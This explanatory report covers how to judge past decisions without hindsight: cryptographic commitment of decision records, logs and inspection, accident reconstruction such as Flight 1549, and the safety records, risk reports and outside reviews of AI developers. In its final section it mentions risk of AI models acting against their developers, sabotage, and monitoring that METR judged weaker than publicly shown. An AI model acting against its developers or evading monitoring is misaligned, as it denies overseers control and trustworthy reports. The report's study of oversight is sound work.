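If someone at the hospital had changed 5% to 15% after the accident, the digests would not match. The random number prevents outsiders from guessing the contents early. Without it, a journalist with a leaked draft that lacked only the percentage could calculate the digest for every whole number from 0% to 100% and see which one matched. The random number's length must also be fixed in advance. Otherwise "12" followed by "5%" and "1" followed by "25%" would both give "125%", and the hospital could later choose between two forecasts.

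A match proves that this exact text existed by the date of publication, but not that it existed when the director made the decision. If the hospital had waited until 13 March to publish the digest, the director would have had ten days to revise the reasons. The date has to come from the newspaper, not the hospital's computers, as the Ontario auditors' clocks show.

A match also does not prove that the record is true, complete or sincere. A director who privately thought the risk was 20% could write 5% and leave out the pharmacist's objection, and the record would still match. The hospital could also refuse to reveal the record, or say it had lost the random number.

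The proof may weaken if someone later breaks the hash function. Anyone who could create two records with the same digest could commit to a 5% risk and a 40% risk at once. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has confirmed a new discovery affecting algorithms in current use. The agency would not name them, so the public cannot tell whether they include hash functions. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) advises organisations to keep pace with unusually fast changes in cryptography. For old decision records, that could mean publishing new digests made with a newer function before anyone breaks the old one.

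### Revealing only the forecasts that came true

Commitments also allow a trick that would be obvious with ordinary published forecasts. Suppose the hospital writes ten records about the number of serious dosing errors in the first month. One predicts none, the next predicts one, and so on up to eight, and the last predicts nine or more. The hospital publishes all ten digests in different places, where they look like meaningless strings. After a month with three errors, it reveals only the record that predicted three.

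The reviewer's check succeeds, and the hospital appears to have foreseen exactly what happened. But one of the ten records was bound to be right, so the match is no evidence of good judgment. The hospital could do the same with two records, one calling the software safe and the other full of warnings.

Selective disclosure can mislead even if every forecast was sincere. Suppose an organisation makes 100 decisions, records a 5% risk of harm for each, and then chooses which records to show:

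| Records | Decisions | Decisions that led to harm | Share that led to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Shown to the reviewer | 60 | 3 | 5% |
| Withheld | 40 | 7 | 17.5% |

The reviewer sees 60 genuine records and concludes that the organisation estimates risk perfectly, when harm was twice as common as the organisation predicted.

### Logs, deposits and random inspection

A numbered, append-only log makes missing records visible. Staff can add entries but cannot remove or replace them, and each entry includes the digest of the one before. If someone changes entry 7, its digest no longer matches the one recorded in entry 8, which breaks the chain from there on. The organisation publishes the latest digest regularly, perhaps every week, because otherwise it could secretly rebuild the chain from entry 7 onwards.

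If each entry also shows which decision it concerns, a reviewer who receives the hospital's correct forecast can see that there are nine others on the same question and ask for them. If the hospital refuses, the reviewer should give the correct forecast no credit. This works only if there is a single log. A hospital that kept ten logs could show the reviewer whichever looked best, so it has to name one official log and one place for publishing its digests before it starts.

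If an organisation deposits its full records with a third party, such as a regulator or an independent archive, reviewers can still get them when the organisation loses its own copies or refuses to release them. The third party dates each record on arrival and releases it under conditions agreed in advance, such as after a serious accident, without needing further permission from the organisation. The third party must be independent and able to keep the records confidential. Deposit may make people less candid, because a court might obtain records they cannot withdraw.

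Neither a log nor a deposit helps if nobody writes a record. An inspector can look for missing records by choosing decisions at random from a separate source, such as a list of software changes or approved spending, and asking for the record of each. If 20 of a hospital's 200 decisions have no proper record, an inspector who checks 20 at random has about an 89% chance of finding at least one of them. If only two records are missing, the chance falls to 19%. Random inspection is therefore good at detecting a habit of not keeping records, but it could easily miss a single decision that somebody deliberately kept out of the file.

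Advance notice of an inspection gives people time to alter a file. King & Spalding, a law firm, describes an auditor who did this after learning that the PCAOB had selected the file for inspection. If the organisation has already published digests of its records, the inspector can detect such a change. To find out whether the records were originally accurate, the inspector needs evidence from outside them, as Berdahl's observers had. An inspector could sit in on a few decision meetings, take notes and later compare them with the organisation's records.

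## How do investigators reconstruct what was known at the time?

Many decisions leave no proper record, and some records are incomplete or false. Investigators then have to reconstruct what the decision makers knew, saw and were trying to do. They use any decision record that exists, along with recordings, messages, instrument data and interviews. Accident investigators have the most practice at this, and they nearly always know the outcome before they start.

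### Why did it make sense to them?

Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, bases reconstruction on the local rationality principle, which is that people do what seems reasonable to them given their knowledge, their goals and the time and attention they have. If an action looks absurd, the investigator has probably not yet understood the situation, and should ask why the action made sense at the time instead of where the person went wrong.

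*State of science evolving perspectives on human error* describes a wider shift in safety research from an "old view", in which human error is the cause of an accident, to Dekker's "new view", in which it is a symptom of trouble in people's tools, tasks and organisation.

Dekker uses the 1995 crash of an American Airlines jet near Cali, Colombia, to show how investigators lose the crew's point of view. The official investigators attributed the crew's errors partly to haste. They quoted the captain's request to keep the speed up, then a remark ten minutes later about having to "scramble to get down". But they drew their evidence of hurry from more than half an hour of flying, and each remark had its own reasons. An investigator who has settled on hurry as the theme will keep finding examples of it.

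Investigators also list what people could have done, such as refusing a change of runway. Such a list may help to prevent another accident, but it does not explain what the crew did. It also makes the flight look like a series of simple choices, though the crew may not have felt they were choosing anything.

Boeing, the aircraft's manufacturer, listed the instruments that would have shown the crew they were turning left, towards the mountains. Dekker replies that information can be physically available without being observable to someone who is busy with other tasks and expects something else. To find out whether information was observable or only available, an investigator has to put it back in the order in which people received it.

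### Flight 1549, second by second

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 took off from LaGuardia Airport in New York, hit a flock of Canada geese and lost almost all thrust in both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published its findings in *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010).

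A reconstruction begins with sources that record when events happened. In this case, these were the cockpit voice recorder, the flight data recorder and radar, and the NTSB synchronised all three to the radar's clock. Dekker advises investigators to describe events at this stage in the words that pilots or doctors would use. A phrase such as "loss of situation awareness" is already a judgement. Investigators should also explain their choice of starting point for the timeline, because every accident has earlier causes.

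The next step is to mark when each piece of information reached each person:

| Time after the bird strike | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Sullenberger sees that both engines are losing speed. |
| 22 seconds | Sullenberger tells the controller that both engines have lost thrust and the aircraft is turning back. The word "mayday" does not get through, because another pilot is transmitting. |
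| 54 seconds | The controller offers a runway at LaGuardia. Sullenberger declines and says they may end up in the Hudson. |
| 1 minute 14 seconds | Sullenberger sees the left engine recover slightly. |
| 1 minute 35 seconds | The controller offers another LaGuardia runway. Sullenberger asks about Teterboro, an airport in New Jersey. |
| 2 minutes 10 seconds | The controller offers a runway at Teterboro. Sullenberger replies that they can't do it. |
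| 2 minutes 42 seconds | The controller, who has lost radar contact, mentions Newark airport, seven miles away. The aircraft is below 300 feet. |
| 3 minutes 32 seconds | The aircraft touches down on the river. |

Sullenberger heard about the three airports one at a time while losing height, and Newark was no longer an option by the time the controller mentioned it. Someone who reads the transcript afterwards sees all three and could easily assume he could choose among them.

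### What existed and what people noticed

The crew could not have used some of the information that existed at the time. Radar had picked up the birds, but they did not appear on the departure controller's screen, which was filtering out unconfirmed echoes. FAA's *US Airways Flight 1549 Accident Board Findings* (2025) includes the finding that this choice of display was appropriate. An investigator who replays the unfiltered radar data sees birds that the controller could not see.

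The first officer also did not know how badly the birds had damaged the engines, so he spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart them. One engine seemed to be recovering at the time. The attempt could look like wasted time to investigators, who learned the extent of the damage when they later took the engines apart.

Airspeed is a harder case, because it was on a display in front of both pilots. Sullenberger told investigators that he had kept the aircraft at its best gliding speed until the flaps came out, and then safely above the minimum speed for a proper margin before a stall. According to the flight data recorder, the aircraft was at or slightly below that minimum for most of the descent. In the last 200 feet it was 15 to 19 knots too slow. The NTSB found that this contributed to the hard landing and fuselage damage.

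Investigators had to reconstruct Sullenberger's workload to explain why a pilot with nearly 20,000 flying hours missed this. Ground-proximity and altitude alerts sounded 15 times in the last minute and a half, and the aircraft's software suppressed the low-speed warning while they were sounding. The controller was talking, the first officer was working through a checklist, and Sullenberger was looking for somewhere to land. The NTSB concluded that stress and task overload were part of the reason.

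The pilots also had conflicting goals. They wanted to restart an engine, but trying to do so took time they needed to prepare for a landing. Turning back would have kept a landing at LaGuardia possible, but Sullenberger called it an "irrevocable choice", and it would have taken an aircraft without engine power over Manhattan.

Written procedures gave limited help. Airbus had designed the three-page checklist for a double engine failure above 20,000 feet, and the crew completed about a third of it. Sullenberger switched on the auxiliary power unit, a small generator, much earlier than the checklist called for. The NTSB judged that this kept the electricity and the aircraft's stall protection working, but a reviewer who only compared the crew's actions with the checklist would mark it as a departure from procedure.

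### Could the aircraft have made it back?

It makes sense to judge the choice only after this work is done. The NTSB fully briefed pilots and then had them fly the same situation in Airbus simulators. In 15 usable runs, the pilots turned for an airport as soon as the engines failed, and eight of them landed successfully. They succeeded in five of seven attempts at LaGuardia's runway 13, two of six at its runway 22 and one of two at Teterboro. One run at runway 13 included a 35-second delay for recognising the problem and deciding what to do, and it failed.

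CBS News headlined its story "Sully Could Have Made it Back to LaGuardia", although the article added that the river had been the better choice in the circumstances. The pilot could have made it back only if he had known immediately what had happened and which way to turn.

One failed run is weak evidence about the effect of the delay. If delayed returns succeeded half the time, a single attempt would still fail half the time. Five failures in a row would be much stronger evidence, because the chance of that would be only 3%. The 35 seconds was also an estimate by people who knew the outcome. It looks plausible, since Sullenberger was talking about turning back after 22 seconds and after about a minute doubted they could, but testing several delays would have been better.

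The immediate turns are more useful evidence. The aircraft loses height while the crew waits, so a crew that first had to work out what was wrong is very unlikely to have had better odds than briefed pilots who turned at once. Those pilots failed in seven of 15 runs, and a failure over New York could have killed people on the ground as well as everyone on board. On this evidence, the NTSB was right to conclude that the river gave the best chance of survival.

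The simulators also provided a fair standard for the landing itself. The aircraft's certification for landing on water assumed that it would descend onto the surface at about 0.5 degrees. Sullenberger came down at 3.4 degrees, which was within the range of 1.5 to 3.6 degrees that pilots came down at in 11 of 12 usable simulator runs. Only an Airbus test pilot, using a special technique, landed at a shallower angle. The NTSB criticised the regulator for never checking whether pilots could achieve the assumed angle without engine power.

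Investigators and the public may have been more generous to Sullenberger because everyone survived. If passengers had drowned, the eight successful simulated returns might have become the main evidence against him. The same timeline and simulations should lead to the same verdict whether or not passengers died, so investigators can check a verdict by asking if they would have reached it had the outcome been different.

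### Interviewing the people who were there

Recordings do not capture what someone expected or considered, so investigators have to ask. The critical decision method is one structured way to do this. Gary Klein's *Critical Decision Method* traces it to a 1988 project in which Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco studied fire commanders for the US Army Research Institute. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, describe it as an extension of the older critical incident technique. According to Brown, Power and Gore (2024), in *Cognitive Task Analysis*, the older technique produces an account of what a person did in an incident, while the newer kind of interview explores what the person noticed, how the setting influenced them and what experience they drew on.

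The interviewer goes over the same incident four times. Suppose that a fire commander ordered a crew out of a house shortly before the floor collapsed:

1. The commander tells the story from beginning to end.
2. The commander and the interviewer build a timeline and mark the points where the commander made a decision or saw the situation differently.
3. The interviewer asks about each point. What did you see and hear? What did you expect to happen next? What were you trying to achieve, and what else did you consider?
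4. The interviewer asks "what if" questions, such as whether the commander would have given the same order if the room had been cooler.

Researchers have also used the method outside firefighting. *Insights on Public Health Professionals Non-technical Skills in an Emergency Response* reports interviews about emergencies, including Ebola outbreaks, with people who had at least ten years' experience. *Understanding capability, opportunity, and motivation for at-home COVID-19 testing in underserved populations* describes a similar four-step interview with members of the public about deciding whether to take a test.

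These interviews are mainly a way to learn how people think, and interviewees usually have little to lose, but someone whose conduct is under review has a reason to tell a flattering story. The order of the questions also matters more in a review, because "what if" questions introduce possibilities that the person may not have considered. In *Opportunities for human factors in machine learning*, the interviewer asked a data scientist how they might have prioritised tasks differently in hindsight. The answer could help improve a project, but it would not show a reviewer what the data scientist had known.

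### Witnesses know the outcome too

An honest witness can also be wrong, since people tend to remember their forecasts as closer to what happened than they were. Wu, Shimojo and colleagues (2012), in *Shared Visual Attention Reduces Hindsight Bias*, describe a 2004 experiment by Harley, Carlsen and Loftus that found a similar error in how people remember what they saw. People watched blurred photographs of celebrities become clearer and named each face as soon as they could. After seeing the clear picture, they believed they had recognised the face at a blurrier stage than they actually had. A witness who says "I could see it straight away" may be making the same mistake.

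Knowing the outcome can make witnesses judge themselves too harshly. Motavalli and Nestel (2016), in *Complexity in simulation-based education*, describe a training exercise in which a medical student and a nursing student treat a patient who feels dizzy. The patient's blood pressure falls slightly, recovers, then drops until his heart stops. Afterwards, the medical student says he should have called for help much earlier, and the instructor agrees. But calling for help would have meant sending away the only other person in the room while the patient still seemed fairly stable. An investigator may be inclined to trust such a confession more than an excuse, although hindsight can produce both.

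Replaying a video can increase hindsight bias. Motavalli and Nestel explain that a recording shows events running smoothly into their outcome, which makes the outcome seem more predictable. They suggest pausing an exercise to discuss it before anyone knows how it ends. Investigators of real events can't do that, but they can ask for the witness's own account before playing any of the recording, then stop it at the cut-off point.

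Researchers have also recorded people's views of a case before and after they learned the ending. Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, gave groups of doctors a case based on a real investigation into a killing by a patient, and revealed one of three endings halfway through the discussion. Doctors who learned that the patient had killed someone stressed the parts of a letter about the risk to others more than they had before, but did not change the treatment they favoured. The published results are preliminary and cover only ten doctors, but they suggest that interviewers should ask "what did you do?" separately from "what stood out?", because the second answer may change more with hindsight.

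### Does seeing through someone else's eyes reduce the bias?

Wu and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on this question. In their first study, 97 people looked at blurred photographs and judged whether each one contained a person. A second group, the evaluators, then estimated how many of these viewers had said yes. Evaluators who saw the clear photograph first gave estimates about 35 percentage points higher when it contained a person than when it did not, even for photographs that the original viewers had judged the same way. The gap was only 8 points among evaluators who did not know what the photographs contained.

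The researchers then used eye-tracking to record where viewers looked. In the final study, 34 evaluators judged half the photographs in the usual way and the other half with moving dots showing where earlier viewers had looked. For photographs with a person in them, the evaluators' average bias fell from 6.7 to 3.2 percentage points.

A comparison group of 37 people never saw the dots, and their bias also fell, from 7.9 to 6.3 points. The difference between the two improvements was not statistically significant, so the study does not show that the dots reduced the bias. The dots did make the estimates more accurate, as the average size of the evaluators' errors fell significantly more with them than without them. Evaluators may have used the dots to tell which pictures had been difficult, instead of lowering all their estimates by a similar amount. For pictures without a person, the dots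 made no clear difference.

These results give reconstruction modest support, because they come from quick judgments of photographs and few investigations have anything as precise as eye-tracking. In a Caltech announcement, Wu argues that a fair judgment needs a record of how people looked at a scene as well as what was in it. The nearest equivalent for office work is an audit trail, which can show that someone opened a report but not that they read it.

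### Testing people who do not know the ending

Investigators can also put competent people who do not know the outcome in the same situation and see what they do. This is outcome-blinded review with the situation replayed instead of summarised. The blinded readings of heart tracings and scans were simple versions of it. The experiment with the photographs suggests that even asking uninformed people to guess what others would do gives a fairer answer than asking people who know the outcome.

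In a good test, participants receive information at the original pace and get no warning that something is about to go wrong. By that standard, the Flight 1549 simulations tested whether a return was physically possible, not what a typical crew would have decided. To learn that, the NTSB would have needed crews who thought they were on an ordinary training flight, and some flights on which nothing went wrong.

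As with any blinded panel, investigators should report how the participants split. People in a simulator are not afraid of dying, and they expect trouble more than they would on a normal working day. They may also share a blind spot with the rest of their profession. A simulator cannot return people to the original moment, though a developer can sometimes give an AI model exactly the same input again.

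### When the messages are missing

Reconstruction depends on what evidence survives. *A retrospective observational study of medical incident command and decision-making* covers the response to the 2011 bombing in Oslo. The researchers had radio recordings, which don't fade as memories do, but rescuers had also communicated in ways the recordings didn't capture. The interviews took place long enough after the attack for memory to be a problem, and one of the researchers was analysing his own decisions.

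The UK Covid-19 Inquiry had difficulty obtaining the WhatsApp messages in which ministers and officials had discussed the pandemic. The government wanted to remove what it considered irrelevant before handing messages over, and the inquiry had to defeat it in the High Court in 2023 to prevent this. About 5,000 messages were still missing from the phone of Boris Johnson, the prime minister at the time. They dated from the end of January to June 2020, a period that includes the decision to lock down on 23 March. Johnson denied deleting them.

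Witnesses also disagreed about conversations. Former health secretary Matt Hancock told the inquiry that he had urged Johnson to lock down in a call on 13 March. The inquiry's lawyer pointed out that Hancock's published diaries did not mention this, and Hancock replied that he had written them without access to all his papers. Johnson's former adviser Dominic Cummings publicly rejected Hancock's account.

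In its November 2025 report, the inquiry cited modelling that estimated about 23,000 fewer deaths in England's first wave if lockdown had begun a week earlier. That estimate does not show what Johnson knew on 16 March. Establishing that depends partly on the calls and messages that are missing or in dispute.

Investigators can fill some gaps from other people's phones, since everyone in a conversation has a copy. When they can't fill a gap, they should mark it on the timeline and give a verdict for each possibility. For example, if Hancock made the call, Johnson had a clear warning ten days before the lockdown; otherwise, the case against Johnson has to rest on other advice. Choosing the version that best explains the deaths would reintroduce hindsight.

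Sometimes there is too little evidence to reach a verdict on an individual. In 1994 a military Chinook helicopter with no voice or data recorder hit a hillside in Scotland, killing all 29 people on board. Dekker recounts that the pilots were held grossly negligent, although they could not give their side. In 2011 the British government set the finding aside after a review concluded that it did not meet the air force's standard, which allowed such a finding against dead aircrew only if there was absolutely no doubt.

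### Can understanding excuse too much?

Dekker argues that people's actions must have made sense to them, because otherwise they would not have acted that way. This is close to true by definition. Even a driver who reads a text message at speed has a reason for doing so, so the principle is useful for explaining conduct but cannot show that the conduct was acceptable. Dekker wants to prevent the next accident and has little interest in blame, but a reviewer who applies the at-the-time standard also has to ask what the person could reasonably have found out.

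For each piece of information that someone missed, the reviewer can ask whether anything should have prompted them to look, how long it would have taken and what was at stake. Sullenberger needed only a glance to check the airspeed, but many other things needed his attention. A reviewer can explain why something happened and still include it in the findings, as the NTSB did when it attributed the low speed to the emergency but listed it as a factor in the damage.

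People who had more time to check a decision have less excuse for not checking it. The hospital director who approved the new prescription software had eleven days to have children's doses tested before the switch. Pressure to end the errors with paper prescriptions might explain the hurry, but it doesn't explain why nobody spent a day on the test.

Airbus had years to consider a checklist for losing both engines at low altitude. It told investigators that it had not done so because its aircraft spend most of their time much higher. The NTSB learned that such checklists were not readily available elsewhere in the industry either. Airbus's reasoning is understandable, but a crew at 3,000 feet has the least time to improvise and arguably needs a short checklist most. A reviewer can accept the explanation and still find that the company should have considered one.

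Not knowing is least excusable when people avoided finding out. An organisation that never commissions a test that might give a worrying result can later say truthfully that it did not know the result, and a timeline that lists only what people knew would protect it. Investigators should therefore also list questions that were raised but never pursued, with the date and the name of the person who could have ordered an answer.

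## What records do AI developers keep of their safety decisions, and who can check them?

An AI developer has to decide whether a new model is safe enough to train further, use inside the company or release to the public. The largest developers publish some of their reasoning, so someone reviewing a past decision usually has some record to work from. But each company chooses most of what it publishes, and few outsiders see the rest.

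### Frameworks, risk reports, system cards and sign-offs

An AI company's safety framework is a standing policy that lists dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets thresholds at which the company expects to need stronger safeguards. In a risk report, the company argues that the danger from particular models is acceptable. When it releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the company's tests of the model and their results. Someone with authority also has to approve the release, and the company normally keeps the record of that approval private.

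| Record | Estimate of risk | Rejected options and dissent | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Thresholds for all models, with no estimate for a single decision | Normally neither | The company can revise it |
| Risk report | Often in words, sometimes with figures | Limitations are common, staff dissent is rare | The company may revise it after outside review |
| System card | Test results, often with a judgment on whether the model reached a threshold | Rarely either | The company can correct it or add to it |
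| Internal sign-off | Depends on the company | The likeliest place for both | Outsiders usually cannot tell |

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its case on misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) into eight claims and grades most of them in words. It rates expected harm from known misalignment as "low" and calls unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive "very unlikely". A later reviewer can check the calibration of these judgments only if the company has tied each phrase to a range of probabilities. This part of the report has sections on limitations, on the review that precedes internal use and on the assessment's reception by Claude, Anthropic's own model, but none on options the company rejected or staff who disagreed. Some of that information may appear under other headings, but a reviewer has no fixed place to look for it.

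For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind published estimates of the harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. It based them on published research, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff's judgment, called them highly uncertain, and used them to decide which dangers to prioritise. That is a sensible use of rough estimates, but a reviewer cannot learn from them what probability of harm the company accepted when it released the model.

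Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a staff group called the Safety Advisory Group recommends whether safeguards are good enough, and senior leaders then decide. The company commits to documenting the reports the group receives, along with the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. This comes close to a decision record, but the public does not see it. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, outside reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment and Anthropic first overall. OpenAI led because of its broader set of tests and its work with external testers. These are good reasons to expect fuller records, but they do not show that the records include disagreement.

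A reviewer also has to find the framework that applied on the day of the decision. Anthropic's August report lists changes to its thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons since the previous risk report. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that the third version of Anthropic's framework dropped commitments to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risk was under control. Calvin also objects that Anthropic wrote a separate and weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules on internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends both changes as necessary for flexibility. A reviewer who applied the current framework to an old release could unfairly hold it to a stricter threshold, or be too generous and excuse a broken promise because the company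 has since withdrawn it.

### Revised reports and private versions

Risk reports can change after publication, as Anthropic's report of February 2026 did. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the report's section on the danger that models could automate research and development. In May, METR (2026) judged that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. The survey had a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

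METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own test results and the lack of any public report, since the release, of the model automating a key field of research. Those are fair reasons for a judgment about the risk in May, but a reviewer of the February decision should leave out evidence that arrived after the cut-off point. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based only on the evidence in the original report. Separating the two questions prevented the absence of a disaster from making the original argument look better than it was.

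METR expected Anthropic to correct the public report, so it published separate reviews of the original version and the planned changes, and recommended the first review to readers. METR (2026) did the same for a report on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6, reviewing versions dated 11 February and 3 March. Revising a report in response to criticism is good practice, but someone who found only the corrected version two years later would credit the company with a better argument than it had when it made its decision.

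The public and private versions of a report can also leave different impressions. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, and wrote that this was more likely to be too high than too low but that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

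The two versions do not strictly contradict each other, but the public one leaves out how close the decision was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reviewer with only the public text might think that Anthropic had been confident, and would then judge it too harshly or too kindly, depending on how things turned out.

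### What the law requires

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closest to requiring a decision record. It is voluntary, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Act lets the European Commission enforce them from 2 August 2026.

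Under the code's safety and security chapter, a company that releases one of the most advanced models gives the Commission's AI Office a report on it. In the report, the company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable, under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold, and how it decided to go ahead. Those conditions serve the same purpose as the field in the hospital's record for what would reopen the decision. The code also asks companies to log changes to their reports and keep safety documentation for at least ten years, but it does not specifically ask them to record staff dissent. The public may get only a summary, and only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

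California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a very high computing threshold. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role in them. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

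SB 53 lets a company redact trade secrets and security details. A company that does so must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted information for five years. This retention rule may be the most useful part of the law for someone reviewing an old decision, but it only preserves what the company wrote, and the law doesn't require a company to record the options it rejected. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

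New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep test records for as long as the model was in use plus five years, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Amendments agreed with the governor replaced much of that text with provisions modelled on California's.

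### Who sees the unpublished record

A law can require a company to keep a document without giving outsiders the right to read it. Most of what the public knows about unpublished safety records comes from evaluators whom the companies have given access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that some information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so evaluators see it and publish their conclusions instead of the information itself.

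The public version of a risk report can leave out evidence that would change a reviewer's judgement. In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, working only from the internal version (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models had limited abilities, rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

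Anthropic had the right to veto that review and to redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a longer METR study. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. This time, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster.

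Greater access gave METR better evidence but also meant that Anthropic had more to redact. Readers of the November study know that material is missing and roughly what kind, which is far better than an unmarked gap, but they have to trust METR on the main conclusion. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. That gives an evaluator a reason to soften its criticism, although METR published its criticism anyway.

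Anthropic announced new terms for METR on 15 October. Six METR employees now have access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

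OpenAI followed in November. Its terms had been much tighter in June, when METR (2026) needed approval from the company's communications and legal teams before it could publish an evaluation of the model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside groups that would work on the company's premises. One of them, METR, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) set out the other two groups' terms in some detail.

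| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Selected models, tests and transcripts for six weeks | Limited to an agreed scope, for six people over four months |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require narrow ones | OpenAI can request them for non-public information | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
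| Other limits on publication | No veto | Nothing about models that only OpenAI uses | Nothing from talks with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot and the choice of evaluators but argues that the pilot falls short of that promise. The terms include some protection against undisclosed omissions. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused, and the unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something and how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

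The rule about employees makes unwritten dissent the easiest evidence for a reviewer to lose. If an engineer objected to a release in a meeting and nobody wrote it down, an interview may be the only way to learn about it, and Apollo could not publish it without OpenAI's confirmation or other proof. OpenAI has a fair reason to want such a rule, because one employee's recollection can be wrong and can also be distorted by hindsight.

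Transluce is barred from discussing internal models, so the public will learn nothing from it about OpenAI's decisions to let powerful models work inside the company. Those are safety decisions too, and Anthropic's August report treats catastrophic harm from outside use as unlikely compared with harm from internal use.

Google's records have also had some outside scrutiny. Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot in February and March 2026 to assess the risk from AI agents inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

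### Subpoenas and dismissals

Outside evaluators can check only what staff have been willing to write or say. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The agency sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News (2026) in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

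The FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices, so a gap between a company's public claims and its private documents could become evidence against it. A company can close that gap by making its public claims more accurate or by writing down fewer doubts. Many lawyers took the second approach after cyberattacks, telling investigators not to write reports. AI companies have less freedom to do this where the law requires written risk assessments, but those assessments will not necessarily be frank. It is too early to know how the subpoenas have affected what staff write.

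On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (2026) reports both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI says an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It calls this a "breach of trust" and says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

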